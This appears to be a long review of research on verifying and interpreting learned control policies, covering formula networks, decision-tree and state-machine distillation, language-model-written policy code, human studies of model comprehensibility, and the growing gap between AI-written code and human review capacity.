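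Selvey and colleagues tried the method on four planning tasks. For a robot that carries balls between two rooms, most explanations used about a quarter of the facts, and the method finished within four hours for 93% of the problems. The other tasks were also small. The sliding puzzle had only three tiles, because the researchers could not train a sparse network that solved larger versions, and ordinary networks were too big for the solver. The method needs an exact description of what each action does and doesn't allow for chance, so it could not yet handle an oncoming driver who may or may not yield.

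### Policies made of logical formulas

If ordinary networks are hard to check, designers can train something else. Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, used networks whose hidden units are logical formulas. Each unit joins some yes/no conditions with "and" or with "or", for example "the truck is at the depot and the road is icy". The last layer gives each action a score,

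score(a) = b(a) + Σ W(a, i) · φᵢ,

where φᵢ is 1 if formula i is true and 0 if it is false. The policy takes the possible action with the highest score.

They trained these formula networks to imitate ordinary ones on 26 problems, such as stacking blocks and driving a truck on icy roads. One version learned only which action the ordinary network chose, and the other learned the ordinary network's score for every action.

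The program checks a policy by sorting states into groups according to a list of conditions and working out which groups the policy could move between. If no route leads from a starting group to a failure, the policy is safe, because grouping can add routes but never remove them. If there is a route, the program adds conditions to divide the groups and tries again. The time limit was 24 hours per problem.

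| Policy | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that failed | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Formula network, learned actions | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formula network, learned scores | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

The check finished for 5 of the ordinary networks, compared with 12 and 16 of the formula networks. In one case it took 43 seconds instead of more than six hours. The formula networks that learned actions also performed about as well as the networks they imitated.

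But most of the additional results were proofs that a policy was unsafe, and neither type of formula network had more proofs of safety than the ordinary networks. The ordinary networks were not safer, since random runs found failures in 18 of the 21 unfinished cases. The comparison also somewhat favours the formula networks, because the researchers trained several versions for each problem and reported the one with the best verification result, but trained each ordinary network only once. The two types also needed different solvers.

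The length of the formulas depended heavily on the conditions they used. In the networks that learned actions, the average formula had 6 conditions when these came from the problem's own description, such as "x = y + 1", and 47 when each named a single value of a variable, such as "x = 3". The shorter formulas were also easier to verify. Similarly, Michie's 428-row chess table was small because someone had chosen good questions.

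Putrich and colleagues describe formula networks as more interpretable than ordinary ones, but they did not test this with human readers. The smallest networks have 128 formulas. At six conditions each, a reader would have to read almost 800 conditions and then add up the weights for every action. A finite-state controller extracted from a network is a policy with a few memory states, and it may be easier to read as well as to check.

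### How understanding shortens a proof

The tools described so far treat a network as a formula to search. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether knowing how a network works would shorten a proof about its accuracy. They trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each.

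One way to prove how accurate the network is would be to run it on every list and count the correct answers, which requires no understanding of how it works. There are 64⁴ lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, or about 17 million. The count is exact, but each number added to the list multiplies the work by 64.

A proof can be shorter if it uses the network's method. The transformer attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. A computer can therefore check how much more the network attends to each number than to smaller ones, and calculate how much the smaller ones could affect the result in the worst case. Each check covers many lists, so the computer doesn't have to run the network on every one.

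Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful accounts of its method led to higher guaranteed accuracy. Researchers can therefore test an explanation without relying on a reader's impression, because a proof based on an account that is wrong or leaves out something important will guarantee a lower accuracy.

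The main obstacle is that a trained network only approximately follows the neat method. Suppose a calculation contains 1,000 deviations of up to 0.01 each. If their signs are random, they will mostly cancel and add up to about 0.3. A proof that doesn't account for their signs has to allow for a total of 10, which may be large enough to change the answer. Superposition would probably make this worse, since interference between features produces many small errors. The experiments also used a task that people already understand completely, so they don't show that the approach would work for a driving policy.

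### Guarantees for more powerful systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending this approach to much more capable AI systems. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of a specified harm.

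Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu has the same structure. Their world model is a set of equations for the motion of two aircraft, their specification rules out near mid-air collisions, and their verifier is the backward search. One advantage is that the parts are reusable. Once experts agree on what counts as a near mid-air collision, they can apply that definition to the table, the networks and every later version of either.

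But the proof is only as reliable as the world model. Bak and Tran assumed that the intruder flies straight, and Sheikhi and Bak found that collisions were far more common when it turned. For a system that works from camera images, the world model may also be unreadable. Kaulen and colleagues describe a test problem in which a network uses images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. To make verification possible, the designers added a second neural network that generates an image from the aircraft's position and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so a reviewer still has to judge whether that network represents real taxiways well enough.

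Specifications can also be wrong. Putrich and colleagues call a policy safe if it never reaches a failure state before reaching the goal, and they note that a policy could meet this condition by circling forever. Similarly, a car that never enters an intersection would never cause a collision there. Designers can require the car to complete its turn within a reasonable time, but then they have to decide what it should do if traffic never clears or an ambulance approaches from behind. Each exception makes the specification longer and harder to review. For open-ended work such as running a factory or advising a patient, nobody has written a complete list of acceptable effects.

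The size of current systems is a further obstacle. Sasaki and colleagues write that verification methods still can't handle the very large networks in many real applications. The controllers in their competition have at most a few hundred neurons per layer. Designers could partly avoid this problem by leaving the large system unverified and having it write a small controller together with a proof, since checking a finished proof is usually much easier than finding one. But people would still have to read the specification and be sure that the controller is the only part of the system that can act.

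A correct proof establishes only the property someone chose to check. Before seeing Yvette's explanation, a reviewer would probably have checked whether the policy ever sends her to the toll gate without a way to pay. The policy passes that check, and the reviewer would not have noticed that the policy depends on the weather.

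## How small readable policies can be before performance falls

A proof can answer one question about a policy, but reviewers who want to know everything it does need a version they can read. Researchers have tried to produce such versions by training a decision tree, a program or a small state machine to imitate a neural network, and have measured how much reward the copy loses. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes readable policies as the most widely used way of explaining what a network trained by trial and error does. It lists 88 works, 34 that build a stand-in for an existing network and 54 that use a policy that is readable in itself.

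Decision trees lose anywhere from none to more than half of a neural network's performance. A tree with a single question can balance a pole on a cart as well as a network does, but in controlling a walking robot, a tree with up to 1,024 leaves earned less than half the reward of the network it copied.

### Training a tree to imitate a network

The simplest approach is to run the network, record each state and the action the network chose, and fit a decision tree to the records. The fitting algorithm works much like Quinlan's ID3, picking at each step the question that best separates the recorded actions. This approach can fail when the tree replaces the network. If a driving network never drifts out of its lane, the records contain no example of how to get back, so a tree that drifts once may keep drifting.

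A method called DAgger deals with this by collecting new examples where the tree actually goes:

1. Run the network and record each state and the action it chose.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Run the tree and note the states it reaches.
4. Compute what the network would have done in each of those states, and add the results to the records.
5. Fit a new tree to all the records and repeat from step 3.

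After a set number of rounds, the researchers keep the best tree.

VIPER, the method of Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on DAgger by concentrating on states where a mistake is expensive. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a).

V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards when the network chooses the actions. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the network takes action a first and then continues as usual, and the minimum is the total for the worst action. On an empty road, the worst action might delay a car by a few seconds, so the weight is small. When another car is approaching, the worst action could cause a crash, so the weight is large and that state appears more often in the tree's training data.

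Bastani and colleagues also constructed an example in which the policy with higher fidelity to the network collects less reward. In simplified form, a corridor has a large prize down a side passage near its left end and a slightly smaller prize at its right end. The network walks left and takes the side passage. A policy that always walks left matches the network at every step except the turn but gets no reward, while one that always walks right differs from the network almost everywhere but collects nearly the full reward.

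In the Atari game Pong, VIPER's smallest tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes, while DAgger without the weighting needed 7,967. The VIPER tree consisted of 384 questions and 385 endpoints, called leaves. A VIPER tree with 64 leaves scored 20 out of 21, so gaining the last point took about six times as many leaves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size, so these figures are upper limits on the tree size the task requires.

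A tree can get a perfect score in tests and still have a fault. In a simplified Pong where the ball bounces off a wall, a tree with 15 questions scored the maximum in its test games. Even with a tree this small, the researchers relied on verification software to find the fault, a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses. Such a repair is much harder in a network.

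### Rewards at different sizes

Two newer studies cover more tasks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) fitted decision trees of up to 1,024 leaves to networks trained on ten standard tasks. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) turned networks with memory into small state machines. Rewards in the table can be compared only within a row.

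| Task | What the policy receives | Readable policy | Its reward | Network's reward | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 4 numbers | 2 leaves | 200 | 200 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Simplified Pong | 5 numbers | 16 leaves | 250 | 250 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Atari Pong | 7 numbers | 385 leaves | 21 | 21 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Running robot | 17 numbers | 4,879 leaves | 4,014 | 4,189 | Bastani and colleagues |
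| Pole on a cart | 4 numbers | up to 1,024 leaves | 488 | 500 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Moon lander | 8 numbers | up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Swimming robot | 8 numbers | up to 1,024 leaves | 355 | 355 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Walking robot | 17 numbers | up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Running robot | 17 numbers | up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 | Ringer and Tokic |
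| Maze | 22 possible observations | 3 memory states | 8.54 | 8.86 | Hudák and colleagues |
| Evading a pursuer | about 158,000 possible observations | 3 memory states | 0.84 | 0.85 | Hudák and colleagues |

The two results for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, are hard to compare as percentages because the original networks differed in strength. The larger tree kept 96% of its network's reward and the smaller one only 56%, but the smaller tree earned more reward in absolute terms because Ringer and Tokic started from a much stronger network. A better runner may depend on finer movements that a small tree can't reproduce, although the two studies may also have used different versions of the simulator.

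The threshold for success also matters. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, lowered some thresholds that they found too strict and counted HalfCheetah as solved at a reward of 3,000, which both trees would reach.

A readable copy can also be larger than the network. If each of the tree's 4,879 leaves holds six motor forces at four bytes each, the leaves alone need 117 kilobytes. A network with 17 inputs, two layers of 64 units and six outputs has 5,702 adjustable numbers, or about 23 kilobytes. Both are far smaller than a policy table, which would have 10¹⁷ rows even if each input took only ten values.

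Smaller copies sometimes do better than the original. On the moon lander, the tree scored 233 and the network 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had adapted too closely to its training and that simplifying it helped. Kohler and colleagues similarly found that only the simpler policies solved Pong.

### Cutting a tree until the reward drops

Ringer and Tokic then shrank their trees. Their best method runs the tree, counts how often it reaches each node, and removes the least visited nodes in batches. After each cut it runs the tree again, and if the reward has fallen too far, it undoes the cut and tries half the batch.

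For most tasks, the reward stayed fairly steady for a while and then fell sharply. The tree for the pole on a cart shrank to six leaves without losing reward. The results for a moon lander with continuously adjustable thrust were less tidy:

| Leaves | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 90% |
| 654 | 83% |
| 126 | 62% |
| 116 | 52% |
| 32 | 78% |
| 29 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves is much easier to read than the one with 116, and it also scores better. But the standard deviations of these rewards are about 90 to 165 points, on a task where the network averages about 260, so some of the rise and fall in reward across tree sizes may be noise.

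Removing rarely visited nodes is risky in a safety-critical policy, because emergency branches are rarely visited. Ringer and Tokic found that some seldom-used nodes are crucial to the reward, so they test every cut. That test protects an emergency branch only if the emergency occurs during the test runs and handling it badly lowers the average reward. The ACAS Xu collisions were so rare in simulation that such a test would almost certainly miss them.

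### State machines for tasks that need memory

A tree that receives only the latest observation can't use earlier ones, for example to tell whether an oncoming car has slowed down. A finite-state controller adds a small memory, which is always in one of a few states. The current state and observation determine the probability of each action and of each next state. For the left turn, the states might be "waiting", "edging forward" and "the other car is yielding".

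In 2018, Koul and colleagues extracted very small state machines from networks that play Atari games. They rounded the numbers in each network's memory so that it could have only a limited number of states. But the number of possible states grows exponentially with the size of the memory. If a memory has ten numbers and each can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible states.

Hudák and colleagues fix the number of memory states in advance. They train an ordinary network with a memory, record its observations and actions, and train a second network to imitate it while storing only which of, say, three states it is in. They then run the second network on every combination of state and observation and record the results in a table, which is the finished controller. Software can calculate the controller's expected reward exactly, whereas the original network's reward has to be estimated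 by simulation.

With three memory states, the controllers came close to the networks on all seven tasks in the main comparison. On the five largest tasks, they also beat a leading conventional planning program. On a rock-collecting task, the conventional program scored −36.9, much better than the network's −48.2 and the controller's −48.7. The controller did poorly there because it closely copied the network's poor policy.

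Small memories reduced performance more when one controller had to handle thousands of variations of a task. In one such obstacle-avoidance test, the performance gap between the network and the controller copied from it widened as the network improved. The gap disappeared when the researchers let the controller keep an unrestricted memory, so the memory limit had caused the loss.

These controllers have only three memory states, but they can still be hard to read. The maze controller has 3 × 22 = 66 entries, which a person could read in a few minutes. The controller for evading a pursuer has about 474,000, which would take five and a half days to read at one per second without a break.

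### Policies that language models write as code

A language model can write a readable policy without a network to copy. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra. Codex read the source code of a simulator and wrote a program to play the game or control the robot, which it could test and revise over at most 1,600 episodes. The finished program ran without a language model and received the same observations as the networks.

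These programs scored higher than standard trial-and-error training on 15 of 16 tasks. In one battle from the strategy game StarCraft, they won every test game, while the trained networks won 6%. Parts of the winning program are easy to follow. A Stalker, which shoots from a distance, retreats if the nearest visible Zealot, which fights at close range, is within 2.8 map units. For a few steps after the Stalker fires, this retreat threshold increases to 5.7. Otherwise it attacks if a target is within range. Someone who has read these rules can predict most of what a Stalker will do.

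The programs did worse on tasks that require precise movement. Zhang and colleagues also gave the agent only recorded data, with no chance to test its programs. Across nine robot-locomotion datasets, the programs averaged 59.9 on a standard scale, compared with 80.6 for the best established method. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, they averaged 17.4, about half what simple imitation scored.

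One of these programs uses kernel regression instead of a set of rules. The agent had ten recorded runs of the HalfCheetah robot, and its program predicts an action by comparing the current state with recorded states and combining their actions. It scored about as well as the recordings. The program may be short, but its behaviour comes from as many as 10,000 recorded steps, so reading the code would tell a reviewer very little about how the robot moves.

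A readable program can also depend on assumptions that are easy to miss. Programs that scored 100% on four grid-world tasks with a 7 × 7 view succeeded at most 1% of the time when the view shrank to 5 × 5, because they misread the new format. The problem could not be detected from the original scores. The explicit rules were easy to repair, and the agent restored nearly perfect results with one revision and no further testing.

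Researchers who design a programming language for policies face a related choice. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its programs to a depth of four because deeper ones, although they perform better, are hard for people to understand. *DiPRL* (2026) warns that if the language lacks something the best strategy needs, such as loops, training may produce a program that is readable but not very good. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) expects a program to be a highly compressed equivalent of a network with millions of weights. The StarCraft rules fit that description much better than the HalfCheetah program does.

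### Where small readable policies fail

In the largest comparison so far, the number of inputs mattered most to whether a small policy could solve a task. Kohler and colleagues distilled networks for 16 tasks into about 40,000 small policies: linear formulas, decision trees, trees that test weighted sums, and small networks. Fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs in their version, and HalfCheetah, which has 17. None solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180.

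They then trained a model to predict from a task's properties how simple a good policy for it would be. The number of inputs accounted for 81% of the model's predictive importance when they measured simplicity by decision time, and 36% when they measured it by size. The sample of 16 tasks is small. The largest trees also had only 128 nodes, so the failure on Seaquest rules out very small policies but is weak evidence about a tree with thousands of leaves.

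Adding an input can greatly increase the number of leaves a tree needs. Under the two-second rule described earlier, a car brakes if its distance to an obstacle is less than twice its speed. An ordinary tree can only compare one input at a time with a fixed number, so it has to approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase. Suppose speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second and distances from 0 to 60 metres are all equally likely. Dividing the speeds into 25 strips, each with its own braking distance, takes 50 leaves and gives the right action in 99% of states. If the braking distance also depended on the slope of the road, a tree with ten ranges of slope would need 500 leaves. A tree that can test weighted sums needs only two leaves for the original rule.

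Robots with many motors are harder still. Each leaf usually holds one fixed action, which for HalfCheetah means six forces, so a tree with 1,024 leaves can produce at most 1,024 combinations. Six motors with only three settings each already allow 729. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves probably explains their poor results on HalfCheetah and the walking robot. Their tree for the swimming robot, which has two motors, matched its network, so continuous control isn't a problem in itself.

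Some policies fail more because of their constants than their structure. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) adds a numerical search for better constants because language models usually guess them, which often makes the controllers they write worse than they could be. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a two-legged walker kept falling until the agent lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two of the program's rules.

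Raw images are the third obstacle, and the successful trees don't take them as input. In Bastani and colleagues' Pong experiment, the network worked from the screen image, but the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the player's paddle. Kohler and colleagues used versions of the Atari games that list the objects on the screen. An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels, and a question such as "is pixel 20,114 bright?" wouldn't mean much to a reader. Whatever finds the ball in the image is effectively part of the policy, but reading the tree doesn't reveal mistakes made at that step.

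These results support part of Rudin's argument that simple models often do as well as complicated ones when the inputs are meaningful. Meaningful inputs seem necessary for a small readable policy, but the robot results show they aren't always enough.

### Why leaf and line counts are weak measures of legibility

Most of these studies judge legibility by size, but size depends partly on how the researchers trained and wrote down the policy. Six leaves were enough for the cart-pole tree, but it grew far more because the limit allowed it. Tree-fitting software may also add a question whose two answers lead to the same action. Merging those leaves makes the tree smaller without changing any decisions.

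Leaf counts also don't distinguish between following one decision and understanding the whole policy. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees with 50 inputs and about 1,801 leaves for each agent. Each decision takes at most 15 questions, which a person could answer in a minute or two, but reading every leaf at ten seconds each would take about five hours. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that such deep trees are explainable, because someone can always trace the rules behind an action, but not interpretable, because people can't do the computation themselves.

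Trees with the same number of questions can also differ in how many they use per decision. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compared trees with 3 to 31 questions and assumed that trees with fewer questions were easier to interpret. With enough questions, lopsided trees came closer to the network's reward than balanced trees of the same size. But a balanced tree with 31 questions uses only five per decision, while a lopsided one may use many more.

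Kohler and colleagues tried to measure both kinds of reading without human judges. As a stand-in for the effort of following one decision, they used the time a computer takes to choose an action. For the effort of reading the whole policy, they used the program's size in bytes. They first rewrote every policy as plain Python with each step written out, because otherwise a policy can be a single line that calls a hidden function, and large and small policies of the same type get almost the same score.

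Decision time and size sometimes rank policies differently. Trees did better than small networks on decision time, but some networks did better than trees on size. Kohler and colleagues consider this a sign that their method works, because earlier writers had made similar distinctions. No type of policy offered the best trade-off on every task. A small network did best on the moon lander, and a tree did best in Pong.

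Decision time is a questionable measure of human effort, though. A processor multiplies two numbers about as fast as it compares them, but a person can see at once that 0.4 is less than 0.5 and needs much longer to multiply 0.969 by 0.437. The largest of these small networks for the moon lander, with two layers of 16 units, needs 448 multiplications per decision. At ten seconds each, a person would take about an hour and a quarter.

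Even a very short policy can be hard to read. One of Kohler and colleagues' examples drives a car out of a valley. The engine is too weak to climb straight out, so the car has to rock back and forth. The policy uses the car's position p and velocity v to compute three scores, and chooses the action with the highest:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

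Few people could tell from these three lines what the car will do. Near the bottom of the valley, though, they simplify algebraically to roughly "push in the direction the car is already rolling", which is easy to remember and apply.

Other measures are meant to estimate how much a reader has to take in. Wang, Xiao and colleagues, in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, kept the network and fitted a separate tree to each neuron they studied to describe when it is active. They measured the number of paths through each tree, the length of each path, and the number of new symbols a reader has to learn. An earlier study had linked measures like these to how quickly people respond to an explanation and how satisfied they are with it.

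On locomotion tasks, the trees averaged four to six paths, depending on the type of network. One neuron followed the phases of the HalfCheetah's stride, and another was most active when the robot was about to lose its balance. These trees are far smaller than those built to replace a whole running policy. But each tree describes only one neuron, and the trees don't show how the neurons combine to set the motor forces, so a reader could understand every tree and still be unable to predict the robot's next movement.

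Ringer and Tokic use leaf count as their measure but doubt that it is sufficient. They point out that a larger tree may be easier to read than a smaller one if its questions are about things people understand. They leave the question of which measures match what people can follow to future studies with human readers.

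## How much of a policy people can review

Researchers can learn which measures of size matter to readers by giving people models of different sizes and asking questions about them. Most such experiments use classifiers, which sort cases into categories, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks. A policy with a short list of actions sorts states by action in the same way, so the results should apply fairly well to reading one decision of a policy, but less well to following many decisions in a row.

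### Tables, trees and rules

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, binary decision trees and two kinds of rules. Such a decision table is much shorter than a policy table, because each entry covers every case that meets its conditions. People answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with the decision tables than with the other formats, and found the tables easiest to use.

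Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) point out in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* that the participants were all business students who had never used any of the formats. The students' tasks included classifying a case and deciding whether two classifiers were equivalent. The preference for tables may not extend to every topic, since a 1992 study found that people preferred trees to tables for games.

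Part of the advantage may come from layout. A table puts each feature in a fixed place, so the eye can run down a column. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) tested this separately by printing rules with and without alignment. Alignment made people much faster, and replacing the conditions with small graphics made them somewhat faster. Neither change reduced accuracy. The time it takes to read a policy therefore depends partly on its layout, which a count of leaves or lines doesn't measure.

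Piltaver and colleagues asked 69 people 98 questions about decision trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The difficulty of a question depended most on the depth of the deepest leaf that people needed to answer it. The deepest leaf in the survey was seven splits down, and even a balanced tree with 1,000 leaves needs about ten splits per decision.

### Seconds per line and per concept

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how reading time grows with the length of a rule set. The rules described which meals or medicines suited an imaginary alien, so nobody could answer from existing knowledge. Participants could see the rules and had to say what the system would recommend, whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

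Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each newly defined concept, such as "bad weather" for "windy or raining", added about six seconds. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions each time instead of defining a term and reusing it.

This raises a doubt about Shapiro's method of making chess rules readable by breaking a question into named parts. But his parts were ideas chess players already had, while the alien concepts were new and each appeared only twice after its definition. A name probably slows readers down until they know it and saves them time afterward, so a program full of its author's own terms may be slow for an outside reviewer to read.

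People found it hardest to say whether changing one fact would change the recommendation. In the experiments on length, this took them 14 to 21 seconds longer than predicting the recommendation, and their odds of a right answer were four to five times lower. A reviewer of the left-turn policy would constantly ask such questions, for example whether the car would still turn if the oncoming driver were going slightly faster.

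Longer rule sets did not lead to significantly more mistakes. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer on harder rule sets instead. The longest rule set had only ten lines. Only about 370 of the 900 people who started remained in the analysis, mainly because the others failed the practice questions, so the readers were better than average.

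### Working through a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the answers of three models and analysed the results of 930. The models were a decision tree, a logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum into a yes or no) and a neural network with three units in a hidden layer. The logistic regression and the neural network needed arithmetic, so a form laid out each multiplication and addition.

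The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer, without giving people space to redo the sums. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so someone guessing would get each question right about 50% of the time and both right about 25% of the time.

| Model | Right on the first input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
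| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

If everyone who failed to work out the answer guessed, a score of 60% correct for the network means that only about one person in five worked it out, compared with slightly more than half for the tree. After the change, people's answers about the network were statistically no better than guessing.

Some people spent more than 30 minutes on a network that a computer could run in a fraction of a millisecond. Slack and colleagues suggest that readers struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations, but the only models that large in their study were networks, so the type of model may also have mattered. The largest of the small moon-lander networks described earlier needs more than 400 operations.

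A reviewer can use a computer to calculate the network's action for one state immediately, but the result does not show what the network does in the next state. With decision trees, people could at least follow a changed input down a different branch, though they made more mistakes as the number of steps grew.

### Clear models and missed mistakes

Someone who can predict a model's output may still not notice when the model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some people could read the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight.

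People who could read the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, as the researchers had expected. But they did not follow those predictions more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who could read the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The second experiment repeated the first with prices closer to the American average and got the same result. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than those with one.

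This seems to have happened because the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those with the clear model were then better at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, the difference between clear and hidden models almost disappeared among people who got a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual.

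Both changes would be easy to copy. A reviewer of the left-turn policy could write down what the car should do in each test state before looking up what the policy does. But to point out the unusual states, a person or program has to know which ones they are. In the ACAS Xu networks, one collision apparently came from a jump between two numbers that represent the same direction, which few people would have thought to flag.

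Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a fault test, but the participants were estimating prices and nobody asked them to look for faults in the model. An engineer whose job is to find errors might do considerably better. But expertise is not always enough. The chess masters at Toronto knew their endgame far better than these participants knew the housing market, and they still could not make sense of the computer's defence.

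These questions also all concern one case at a time, but a policy's faults can arise from the order of its decisions. A person could read all 16 leaves of the Pong tree with 15 questions in a few minutes and find every action sensible, because the paddle missed the ball only when one leaf's action moved it into a state where another leaf's action moved it back.

### When AI systems write the code

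Programmers review much longer texts than these, usually one pull request at a time, which is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can examine before it is merged into the code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer.

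The company reached that point in ten months. By then, AI tools were writing about 90% of the pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
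| Automated review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total also grew much larger, the number of unreviewed pull requests rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and the extra pull requests went through without it.

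Developers did not undo merged changes more often, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would not detect faults that nobody has noticed yet. The AI reviewers may also have done the job well, or human review may have caught few serious faults in the first place. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so results at other firms may differ.

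Evidence from code review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted the weight given to each contributor. Among operators of fleets of AI agents, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

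AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. He et al. found no difference in rounds, but AI-written pull requests at their company took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

Many reviewers now use AI. In the developer survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% said they used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% to decide which changes deserved their attention. But 89% also checked whether the AI's comments were valid, which takes time. The results do not support the idea that AI review removes the problem of volume. However, the survey can't separate cause from effect, because developers with the most to review may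 be the most likely to use AI. It also relies on self-reports, which are weak evidence of how many faults reviewers miss.

### Time to review a large policy

He et al. did not measure how many lines a reviewer covers in an hour, so an estimate for a whole policy has to start from assumed speeds. Suppose a reader needs five seconds to read one question in a tree, one action or one line of code. Judging whether a leaf's action is right might take one minute, because the reader has to picture the situation that the questions on its path describe. Suppose also that careful code review covers 300 lines per hour.

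A tree with 1,000 leaves has 999 questions, and a reader who goes through it branch by branch reads each question only once. I assume that the tree is balanced and that 200 lines of the program run for each decision.

| What the reader does | Tree with 1,000 leaves | Program with 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Follows one decision | 50 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Reads everything once | 2.8 hours | 14 hours |
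| Judges everything once | 17 hours | 33 hours |

At four hours of concentrated work a day, judging the tree takes about four days and judging the program more than eight. The speeds behind these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. At Lage and colleagues' one second per line, the tree would take only 17 minutes, but that figure measures how much longer people take to find the relevant rule in a slightly longer list, not how long they take to decide whether the rule is good.

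These times also don't include checking how one decision follows another. If each leaf can lead to five others at the next step, reviewing all 5,000 pairs at one minute each would take 83 hours. Each pair covers only two steps, while the ACAS Xu encounters lasted up to 159.

The error rate for trees in Slack and colleagues' experiment was 23%. A reviewer who did far better and misjudged only 2% of the leaves would still be wrong about 20 of them. Some of those errors would be false alarms, which take more time to resolve, and one might be overlooking the fault that mattered. With only two hours, the reviewer would get through 120 leaves and, if a single leaf were faulty, would have a 12% chance of reaching it.

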